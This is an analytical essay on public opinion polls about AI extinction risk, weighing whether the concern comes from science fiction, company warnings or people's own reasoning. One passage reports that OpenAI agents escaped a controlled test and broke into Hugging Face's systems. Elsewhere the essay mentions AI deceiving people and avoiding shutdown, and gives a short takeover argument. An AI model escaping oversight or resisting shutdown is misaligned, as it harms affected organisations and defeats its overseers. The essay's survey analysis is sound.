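Most Americans have seen at least one film of this kind. For CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), interviewers telephoned 1,021 adults that February and asked them to name the best film about AI from a list. *I, Robot* won with 27%, ahead of *The Terminator* with 18%, and only 19% had seen none of the films. In the same poll, 30% thought artificial intelligence a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, but CBS did not report whether these were the people who had seen the films. (It was not an entirely solemn poll. Another question asked where people would hide from a robot army, and 3% chose Stephen Hawking's house.)

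People also say that they learn about AI from entertainment. In a 2019 survey by Blumberg Capital, 58% of consumers said they got their information on AI from films, television or social media. This figure doesn't isolate entertainment, because television includes the news and social media includes all kinds of content, including Elon Musk's posts. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues asked about these sources separately. In July 2019 they surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and asked those who had heard of AI where they had learned about it over the past year. Films or television shows came third, with 40%, behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%). "Tech industry leaders" was also an option but did not reach the top five, though people who saw an executive on the news may well have ticked "TV reports" instead.

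When people describe AI in their own words, fiction comes up less often. Brewer and colleagues used a March 2020 survey in which 1,936 American adults gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Another 13% gave some kind of Pandora's box answer, but only 56 people, or 3%, talked about AI taking over or ending the world. By far the most common single answer was "robots".

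*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people online, a sample representative of the British population. The 85% who had heard of AI judged eight short claims about its future, made up of four hopes and four matching fears from Cave and Dihal's earlier analysis of English-language stories. For example, the hope that AI will make a country militarily dominant was matched with the fear of an uprising, which the survey worded as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". That wording doesn't mention deaths, so agreement with it is only a rough measure of concern about extinction.

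| The fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and in relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| People enhance their bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

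The idea of an AI uprising was well known, and far more respondents found it concerning than the 7% who found it exciting. We would expect this if science fiction had shaped people's views of AI. However, only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, too few for Cave and colleagues to draw conclusions about its influence.

The third row of the table is some evidence against the view that stories cause the fear. Since 51% were concerned about people preferring AI's company and only 20% had heard of the idea, at least 31% were concerned about something they did not remember hearing before. Some may have seen a film about it and forgotten. But the survey also asked about AI as "the perfect friend", which the researchers meant as a hope, and 30% were concerned about that while only 11% were excited. Cave and colleagues think that respondents saw the drawbacks behind the cheerful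 wording. If so, people can find a reason to worry about AI just from reading a short description of it, whether or not they have seen a film about it.

None of these surveys predates the celebrity warnings of 2014, so they can show that people knew the stories, but not that they were afraid before Musk and Hawking spoke. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey with the same limitation, in which 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

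### Whether watching changes what people think

In the simplest comparison, frequent science-fiction viewers are more favorable toward AI than people who don't watch the genre, though they might be expected to be more afraid if films were the source of the fear. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views of AI technology* (2020), 67% of frequent viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

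People who enjoy technology probably choose to watch films about it, so the link doesn't mean that *The Terminator* makes people like AI. The figures come from the same March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues analysed. Once they took account of differences such as sex, education and how closely people followed technology news, science-fiction viewing no longer had a clear relationship with support for AI. Viewing didn't predict Pandora's box answers either, but following technology news did. This fits the view that the fear comes from the press better than the view that it comes from films.

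Brewer and colleagues also interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. This was a better test than a single survey because it could show whether viewing in March predicted a change in attitudes by the autumn. Viewing predicted a change only in combination with other habits. More viewing went with falling support among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, and with rising support among people who followed technology news. These effects were small, and adding them barely improved the model's predictions. Films may have little effect until people discuss them, but the survey did not record what the conversations were about.

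One study gives the view more support but doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. People who believed that films, television and games depict AI realistically were more likely to think of AI as apocalyptic robots, or as potential emotional partners, than as something that takes jobs or conducts surveillance. Trusting the films may have led them to expect killer robots, but someone who already expects killer robots will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic. Most of the respondents were also optimistic about AI, even though they lived in the country that made the film.

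An experiment by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young avoids this problem. They described it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and called the weapons "killer robots" in only some of the questions. They also gave participants a list of hit films and television shows, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the participants did this before giving their opinions, so they had science fiction fresh in their minds, and the other half did it afterwards.

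Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Carpenter and Young concluded that the public's opposition has more to do with legitimate fears about the weapons than with films or campaigners' language.

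Their result seems to contradict the Delaware figures, since fans are more hostile in one study and keener in the other. But the questions were different, and a person can want better AI and still object to arming it. None of these studies measured concern about extinction. That gap matters because most people have no experience of the subject to compare with what they see in a film, and Nader and colleagues cite earlier research in which fiction changed people's beliefs most when it was their main source of information.

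A deeper problem with comparing heavy and light viewers is that almost everyone may have been exposed to the stories. If four out of five adults have seen one of these films, and the rest have absorbed the plot from jokes, posters and newspaper illustrations, one more viewing of *The Matrix* would add little. Frequent viewers and non-viewers could then be equally worried even if the stories were entirely responsible for the fear. This defence is reasonable, but it means the view needs evidence from people who grew up with different stories.

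### Comparing countries

Kelley and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They asked people in eight countries what feelings came to mind when they heard "artificial intelligence", and coders sorted the answers into groups. Between 30% and 33% of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and France gave worried answers, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. The researchers note that the high figures in the English-speaking countries fit other researchers' claims about how threatening popular portrayals of AI are there.

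Most of these gaps have other possible explanations. The panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria consisted of people with internet access, who tend to live in cities, and the average Indian respondent was 30 years old, compared with 44 in the United States. Indian panelists are also known among pollsters for giving answers they think will please. The worried answers included fears about privacy and jobs.

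South Korea is a more interesting case because it is rich and its respondents were only slightly younger than the Americans, but less than half as likely to express worry. They were also the most likely to give "futuristic" answers (38%, against 19% in the United States), a category that includes robots and the names of science-fiction films as well as neutral words like "advanced". So people can apparently associate AI with robots and the future without finding it especially frightening. Different stories might explain this. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much happier with the idea of AI as a friend. But South Korea also has the world's highest density of industrial robots, and respondents there talked about checking the fridge from their phones. Kelley and colleagues think this familiarity may explain the answers. Hollywood films are also shown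 in South Korea, and the study did not measure which stories people in each country knew.

Other comparisons suggest that national culture matters less. Brauner and colleagues cite a large 2025 cross-cultural study that found individual differences shape people's views of AI more than culture does. They also describe a comparison of Chinese and German participants in which fear of AI was associated with neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious, in both groups. A nation's stories might still affect how much its people worry on average, but nobody seems to have separated that effect from those of age, wealth and everyday contact with machines.

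### Hollywood is an elite industry too

A critic of elite messaging could accept the argument about films and still say that the public's fear came from elites, because film studios are large companies run by rich people. The fear would have come earlier, and from the film industry rather than the tech industry.

This is a good reply to the broad claim that ordinary people did not think of the danger themselves, but it does not support the narrower accusation that AI companies manufactured the fear for their own benefit. A film studio makes money when people buy tickets, whether or not they buy AI or support licensing rules for it, so if films like *The Terminator* caused the fear, the motives of AI executives like Sam Altman do not explain it.

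The sources are also hard to separate. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, advised Kubrick on *2001*, so expert ideas had entered the films by 1968, though whether later experts took their fears from films is a separate question. Newspapers also draw on the films. Cave and colleagues describe British tabloids illustrating quite harmless stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator, so they were surprised that poorer and less educated respondents were *less* likely to have heard of the uprising, at 39% against 47% of the better-off. Campaigners borrow from fiction too, most obviously in the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Researchers had often asserted a link between fiction and policy but rarely observed it, so for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* Carpenter interviewed leading figures in that movement and attended its events. She already doubted that the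 name frightened anyone, because earlier polling had found the same support for a ban whatever pollsters called the campaign. She concluded that such groups were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

Studios also respond to what audiences like. They keep making films about murderous machines because people pay to see them, which suggests that viewers already found the idea frightening. Shelley wrote her story before film studios existed. Tracing the fear from executives to film-makers to novelists doesn't explain why the story works on people, and part of the explanation must lie with the audience. Cave and Dihal suggest that fears about machines may grow out of hopes for them. People who want a machine powerful enough to defeat their enemies can see that it might also defeat its owners.

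### A vivid picture is not a probability

Knowing the plot of *The Terminator* cannot by itself explain why someone tells a pollster that AI is likely to end humanity, because something has to persuade them that it could really happen. Hardly anyone expects a dinosaur attack, even though *Jurassic Park* has helped people picture one in great detail.

Older stories about machines may explain part of the fear. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), a review of psychological research, argues that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely and how much weight they give to different risks. The British survey is consistent with this, since the four best-known claims about AI were also the four that the most people thought likely, and few expected the unfamiliar ones to come true. But the claims also differed in plausibility. "AI might make our day-to-day lives easier" is a safer prediction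 than "we could live forever", and people may repeat some ideas more often because they are more believable.

A story can also matter by making later warnings more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people read a warning that would be five times as probable if the danger were real as if it were not. The first person had put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and the second, who had always half-believed the films, at 1 in 10. A new estimate comes from multiplying the old odds by five:

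- First person: odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or about 0.5%.
- Second person: odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

The same warning barely affects the first person but alarms the second. On this account, the films provide no new evidence, and the second person may have been foolish to start at 1 in 10. But the films would still greatly affect what people tell pollsters.

Some experimental evidence points towards such a combined effect. In an earlier study described by Brewer and colleagues, Bingaman and others showed people images of AI paired with different descriptions of it. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, with a Pandora's box description, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with a description of social progress. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that hopeful and alarming descriptions had little effect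 on opinions about AI, though participants' comments suggested that they drew on films about killer robots to understand it. Both studies measured general attitudes, so it remains a guess that concern about extinction works the same way.

Old films cannot explain the timing of the concern. *The Terminator* was thirty years old when talk of existential risk from AI took off on Twitter in late 2014, and it didn't change in the spring of 2025, when Americans' concern about extinction rose. Old films also can't easily account for the growing gap between American liberals and conservatives, since both groups grew up with them. Science fiction could have made all of these people easier to alarm, but something more recent must have alarmed some of them and not others.

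## The view that people are drawing their own conclusions

People may have thought about AI and decided for themselves that it could be dangerous, rather than getting the concern from executives or films. Most have used AI or read news about it, and many have firm opinions about the companies that make it. They could conclude from this, rightly or wrongly, that AI could cause human extinction.

### An argument that needs no expertise

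The basic argument that AI could cause human extinction is short. Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. A group that is far more capable than another usually gets its way, which is why the survival of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Nobody has shown how to ensure that such machines would have goals that match ours, or that we could stop them if they didn't. So they might overpower us, and we might not survive.

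Each step is open to objection. AI may never become that capable. A machine, such as a chess program, can be very capable without wanting anything. Engineers may also learn to control advanced systems before anyone builds them. But people don't need to know how AI works to follow the argument, or to think of it themselves. Cave and colleagues' British respondents seem to have spotted drawbacks from one-line descriptions.

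Politicians use the argument too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that once AI surpasses human intelligence, it "could escape our control with catastrophic consequences". He had written a day earlier, according to Common Dreams, that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. Both posts are elite messaging, but readers can assess the later one for themselves, while accepting the earlier one requires trusting someone.

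Some poll results look like the product of this reasoning. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. People who reason step by step should be more confident about the loss of control, because destruction requires something further to go wrong. However, respondents could also have picked up both ideas from the same warning.

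The public also emphasizes different dangers than campaigners do. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Campaigners who warn of extinction mostly have the second danger in mind, so the public isn't simply repeating them. The poll is weaker evidence against the influence of AI companies, which warn about criminals as well as rogue machines. It also suggests that the argument about superior machines is not most people's main reason for worrying.

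Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov conducted for the company in November and December 2025. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic points out that the most common fears have precedents in older technologies, since automation had already put people out of work and social media had spread misinformation. People can learn from those cases, but no earlier technology has wiped out humanity, so fear of extinction needs some other basis.

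### What people have seen AI do

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened as they have used it more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact and about how businesses use it.

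People can conclude from a chatbot's mistakes that AI is unreliable, and from its successes that companies will put it in charge of things anyway. Its mistakes can therefore be a reason to fear it, even though an incompetent machine is less likely to take over the world. In December 2025, YouGov found that 28% of British adults trusted AI at least somewhat to give them information, but only 14% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Most (72%) said they would never trust it to act on their behalf without approval for each action. In the same research, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. These figures don't show that one belief led to the other, but the objection to AI acting unsupervised is close to what many researchers worry about.

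People can also learn about AI's behaviour from news reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Someone who heard about the break-in could tell without an expert that OpenAI had lost control of its own software. By September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported.

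The break-in cannot explain why 53% of Americans already thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. It also did little to people's expectations of AI in their own lives. In September 2026, 53% expected it to do more harm than good, about the same as in March. (They may reasonably have thought that a break-in at a technology company had little to do with their own daily lives.)

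When people explain their views in their own words, they mostly talk about ordinary life. In May 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Britons what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and to follow up on their answers. A teacher said it was hard to tell whether students had done their own work. A National Health Service employee expected AI to take over compiling reports at the office. One man thought AI might speed up military decisions so much that the public would have no chance to object. Another complained of "vested interests and hype" and expected AI to be less widely used than its promoters claimed.

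These people were clearly thinking for themselves, and several reasoned from their jobs. However, none of the answers that YouGov published mentions extinction, and one young woman thought that AI could not surpass human intelligence. The interviews followed a question about taxing work done by AI, which probably led people to talk about employment, and YouGov chose which answers to print. Even when surveys asked open-ended questions about causes of extinction, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. So there is good evidence that people have their own reasons for disliking AI, but little record of how those who fear extinction from AI would explain that fear.

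### Distrust of the people in charge

How dangerous a technology is depends partly on who controls it. Someone could believe that advanced AI would be safe if it were controlled carefully and still fear it because they don't trust the people controlling it to be careful.

Many Americans seem to hold both beliefs this requires. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute. Half thought advanced AI would very likely seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Half expected developers to use minimal safeguards when building "expert-level" AI, which can work independently at the level of skilled professionals.

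In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is more believable because an AI company published it even though it reflects badly on its own industry. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

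People don't expect the government to make up for this. In March 2026, 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that it was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll in which 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% preferred Democrats, and 24% saw little difference between them.

Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because people distrust many industries without expecting them to end humanity. People who fear extinction from AI must also believe that it could become powerful enough to cause it. They might have got that belief from their own experience, a film or an executive.

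### Why believe someone you distrust?

Widespread distrust of AI companies makes it harder to explain the public's fear as something the companies manufactured. If three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, it is unclear why they would believe those leaders about something that sounds as unlikely as human extinction.

Part of the answer is that trust has several meanings. Anthropic asked whether people trusted companies to make decisions, not whether they believed what companies said. A person can think an executive is reckless and still believe him when he says the product is dangerous. That admission is more worrying from a reckless executive than from a careful one.

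People may also find a warning persuasive because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. If a tobacco company admitted that its cigarettes caused cancer, people would believe it even if they believed nothing else it said. Someone might think that an AI company would publicly warn of extinction half the time if its technology were dangerous, but only one time in twenty if it were safe, because frightening customers is bad for business. For that person, a warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real. But someone who thinks that fear helps sell AI might expect a warning half the time in either case, and then the warning provides no evidence of danger.

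So the effect depends on what people think the warnings do for the companies. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* argues that they hurt the companies, and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy attention spans. But insiders can be cynical about each other's warnings. Sam Altman called Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access.

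Most of the public doesn't seem to share Altman's suspicion. In the September 2026 poll that Landymore describes, only 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Even if all of them also distrusted the leaders, nearly half of Americans would distrust the leaders without dismissing their warnings as marketing, though the two figures come from different polls and some people may have been unsure. Neither pollster asked whether people saw the warnings as admissions against interest, so this explanation of the puzzle remains a plausible guess.

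If this explanation is correct, it supports one part of the manufactured-fear view and weakens another. Company warnings could have raised concern despite the distrust, as the view's causal claim requires. But the people they persuaded would have been reasoning about the speaker's motives rather than accepting whatever an authority told them. They could still be wrong about those motives. If the critics are right that talk of doom helps sell AI, these people have mistaken marketing for an admission against the companies' interests.

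The puzzle is also smaller for other speakers. Jacob Coxon gave up his job when he issued his warning, and people may regard Geoffrey Hinton as an independent expert, so distrust of chief executives is no reason to ignore either of them.

### Deference and manipulation

A person who worries about extinction because Hinton does may still be drawing their own conclusion, because they have judged him worth trusting, just as a patient who follows a doctor's advice has made a judgement about the doctor. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because experts told them so, and hardly anyone calls that belief manufactured.

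Deferring to a speaker is reasonable if people have reason to think the speaker knows the subject and is honest, and would reconsider if they lost that reason. Many people do seem to distinguish between speakers in this way, since trust in independent experts was nearly three times as high as trust in AI companies in Anthropic's survey. In the Bryson Gillette survey, university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, and one respondent in five trusted nobody.

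However, experts disagree about extinction, and most people can't tell which of them are right. Someone who sees Hinton and Gary Marcus contradict each other on television may side with the one whose view fits the films they have seen. Even when people defer sensibly, their concern still comes from elites. Those who adopt Hinton's view after checking his credentials have used their own judgement to decide whether to trust him, but they are relying on his judgement about AI.

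People who learn from a warning can give the same answer in a poll as people who are manipulated by it. A speaker informs people by giving them evidence, an argument or an honest opinion. The speaker is manipulating them if the warning persuades them only because they don't know something about it, such as that the speaker doesn't believe it.

A useful test is whether the warning would still persuade people who knew how and why the speaker came to make it. Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% passes if he sincerely believes it, even if it is wrong. The same figure would fail if it came from an executive who thought the risk negligible and wanted to impress investors. If the executive instead gave the argument about more capable machines, exposing his motives would not weaken the argument. Critics who uncover a bad motive therefore still have to answer the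 speaker's arguments.

Honest statements can be harder to classify. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned enormous potential benefits and controversy over whether to develop the technology at all. The sentence about timing fairly reports what some researchers think, but it leaves out those who expect a slower transition. Respondents might have given it less weight if they had known that a campaign group would publish the results.

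### Does concern rise with knowledge?

If people base their concern about extinction on what they know about AI, those who know more should differ in their concern from those who know less. They could be more concerned or less, because learning about AI could reveal its dangers or its limitations. YouGov found at the end of 2024 that Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about extinction than the public as a whole. Other surveys have compared people by quiz score, employment or use of AI, though some asked about broader worries than extinction.

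| What people reported | Source | Less knowledge or use | More knowledge or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, late 2024 | 36% (all adults) | 49% (know a great deal) |
| Very concerned about AI in general | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 31% (know hardly anything) | 50% (know a great deal) |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI in general | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% (know hardly anything) | 79% (know a great deal) |
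| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 48% (low quiz score) | 79% (high quiz score) |
| Concerned that some technology will end the human race | YouGov, 2026 | 41% (all adults) | 43% (have worked in technology) |
| Worried that AI will displace jobs | Anthropic, late 2025 | 70% (don't use AI) | 54% (use it at work daily) |

The 49% in the first row comes from about 130 people, so its margin of error is roughly nine points. The figure for everyone else works out at about 34%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People who say they know a great deal may also be confident rather than well informed. In the Bryson Gillette survey, those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge had views similar to those of people who did badly on the quiz, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development of advanced AI.

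The quiz is a better measure because it tested what people knew about AI's current abilities. But its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people inclined to believe alarming things about AI scored higher. Low scorers were also less likely to call anything a good reason for or against AI, perhaps because they had thought about it less. That tendency doesn't explain the whole gap, because high and low scorers differed by 31 points on extinction and by at most 17 on any of the benefits of superhuman AI.

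People who use AI seem to worry about it less. About 6% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used it every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than the public about every harm the survey listed. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt new technology early. That is likely, but the finding still gives little evidence that using AI products makes people afraid.

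The link between knowledge and concern is harder to interpret because people often learn about AI from the same sources that carry the warnings. High scorers on the quiz relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news media, so they may have been more concerned because they understood AI better or because they had heard more warnings about it. Brewer and colleagues found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box, which fits either explanation.

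The low scorers' answers are evidence against the view that the companies caused the fear. They trusted AI executives and engineers as much as university researchers, and many wanted technology companies to decide how to develop AI. If people were afraid because they believed the companies, this group should have been among the most afraid, but it was the least afraid. However, they were also the least likely to have thought about AI's long-term effects, so they may have missed the companies' warnings altogether.

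## Whether the concern existed before the warnings of 2023

If the 2023 warnings created public concern about extinction, almost nobody should have reported that concern in 2022. To check, we need survey questions asked in the same words before and after the warnings, but few exist. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only one point in time.

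Two pollsters asked about AI as a threat to human existence before the warnings of 2023. In the spring of 2015, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth University (2023) put the same question to 805 adults in late January 2023. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick possible causes of human extinction from a list. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) provides yearly figures from 2021 on unease about AI in general.

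| Type of question | Pollster | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Monmouth University, US | Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Stand-alone | YouGov, US | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
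| Pick-list | YouGov, Britain | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (early 2022), 17% (2023) |
| Government planning | YouGov, Britain | The government should plan for threats from robots and AI | 27% (2016), 43% (January 2022), 64% (2023) |
| General unease | Pew Research Center, US | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |

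### Was most of it already there?

The simplest way to estimate how much of the concern is old is to divide the earlier figure by the later one:

- Monmouth: 44 ÷ 55 = 80%
- YouGov's British pick-list: 5 ÷ 17 = 29%

Four-fifths of the concern in 2023 already existed in 2015, according to Monmouth's figures, but less than a third of it existed in 2016, according to YouGov's. People can therefore accurately cite Monmouth to show that the fear is old or YouGov to show that it is new.

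The disagreement mostly disappears if we measure the increases in percentage points. Monmouth's figure rose by 11 points and YouGov's by 12. Their percentage increases differ so much because Monmouth's series started at 44% and YouGov's at 5%.

The same change in opinion can produce both results. Imagine 100 people, of whom 44 worry about AI but only 5 consider it one of the three biggest dangers. Then news makes everyone take AI a little more seriously. Eleven people who weren't worried start to worry, and 12 who were already worried move AI into their top three. Now 55 people worry, and 17 would choose AI from a list when asked for the top three dangers.

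Similar gaps appear within each country, so the difference between Americans and Britons does not fully explain the gap between the two polls. When YouGov gave Americans the pick-list in August 2025, 16% chose AI, although 43% had expressed concern on the stand-alone question that June. In Britain, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults in January 2022. Only 7% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 43% of the same people wanted the government to make contingency plans for it. Support for such planning was 27% in 2016, which is 42% of the 2023 level of 64%.

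So the right figure depends on the claim. Monmouth's polls refute the claim that Americans had never considered AI a threat to humanity until the letters of 2023. The pick-list supports a more modest claim, that something moved AI from a rarely chosen threat to one of the most chosen. In January 2022, as many Britons chose a solar flare as chose AI, and more than twice as many chose the bees dying out.

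### Weaknesses of both measures

When people choose likely causes of extinction from a list, their answers follow the news closely. YouGov reported that the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while the shares for other causes barely changed. AI's ten-point rise in 2023 could be a similar response to headlines. Britons also did not become more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes, so they may have changed their minds about the most likely cause without becoming more pessimistic overall.

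Competition between causes can even reverse political differences. In the American pick-list poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. That doesn't mean Republicans worry more about AI, because 56% of Democrats chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for anything else. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report on Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, found the same pattern when people could choose only one cause. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, and some Republicans who didn't choose climate change seem to have chosen AI instead.

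Stand-alone questions have the opposite problem, because they make it easy to express concern about almost anything. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, even though no industry had spent years warning them about aliens. If a quarter of people would express concern about any extinction threat a pollster named, only the rest of Monmouth's 44% and 55% would reflect concern about AI in particular. Subtracting 25 points from both figures lowers the old share from 80% to 63% (19 ÷ 30). This is only an illustration, since the alien figure comes from a different pollster and some people may sincerely fear aliens, but it shows how much the 80% depends on taking every answer at face value.

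Monmouth's wording may also have raised the level of worry it recorded. Its interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspect makes people imagine hostile machines. In January 2023 Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Less than three months later, Elsey and Moss estimated 48%, using a different description and more answer options. Since Monmouth used the same description in both years, the wording affects the level of worry more than the rise.

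The size of the rise is uncertain because the samples were small. Given Monmouth's published margins of error, it could be anywhere from 4 to 18 points. Most of the increase was in the share of people who were "very" worried, which grew from 16% to 25%, while the share who were "somewhat" worried grew from 28% to 30%.

In Monmouth's 2023 poll, a majority of Americans said they were worried about AI's threat to human existence. The poll finished on 30 January, about two months before the open letter and four months before the extinction statement. This is the best evidence that the 2023 warnings did not create the concern.

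The Monmouth poll doesn't show whether the warnings added to public concern, because Monmouth did not repeat the question afterwards. YouGov's figure of 46% in April is lower, but this isn't evidence that concern fell, because the two pollsters asked different questions and reached people in different ways. Their results by age also differed. In Monmouth's telephone poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's online poll, 60% of people under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The age pattern is unlikely to have reversed in ten weeks, so the difference probably comes from the methods.

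### Other polls from before 2023

Several pollsters asked only once about AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes three of these polls from 2017 and 2018. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, reported another from April 2019 by the pollster Scott Rasmussen.

| Year | Pollster | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
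|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Morning Consult | 2,200 adults online | Agree that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% |
| 2018 | Brookings Institution | 1,535 adults online | AI is a threat to humans | 32% |
| 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 adults online | Very advanced AI would be extremely bad, a category that included extinction | 12% |
| 2019 | Scott Rasmussen | US voters | AI is at least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% |

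*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, is the most careful of the four surveys. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54%. When asked how the machines would affect the world, 26% of respondents expected a good outcome, 21% a neutral one and 34% a bad one, while 18% didn't know. The 12% in the table are the most pessimistic part of the 34%. Some of them may have been thinking of disasters short of extinction, so the share who expected AI to end humanity was probably smaller.

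That is far below Monmouth's 44%, but the two results are compatible. Someone who thinks AI will most likely be good but has a small chance of causing catastrophe can tell Monmouth they are worried and tell Zhang and Dafoe they expect a good outcome.

Morning Consult's 50% is much harder to accept. Anyone who believed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat should choose it from a list of causes of extinction, but Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that only 4% of Americans chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and "existential threat" can mean little more than "serious problem". The statement also closely resembles Elon Musk's famous line from 2014, so it may have sounded familiar.

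These polls differ too much to form a trend, so the drop from 50% to 32% and the later jump to 57% are not evidence that opinion changed. The polls do show that large numbers of Americans were willing to call AI a threat to humanity years before ChatGPT. In another survey on the AI Impacts list, from 2020 or 2021, 51% thought people would be unable to control AI.

In March 2023, just before the open letter, Public First asked 2,052 Americans about seven dangers over the next 50 years. Although 56% were worried about AI, it ranked sixth for worry. It ranked last as a possible cause of a breakdown in civilisation, with 28% considering that risk real. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction within a century at 1%.

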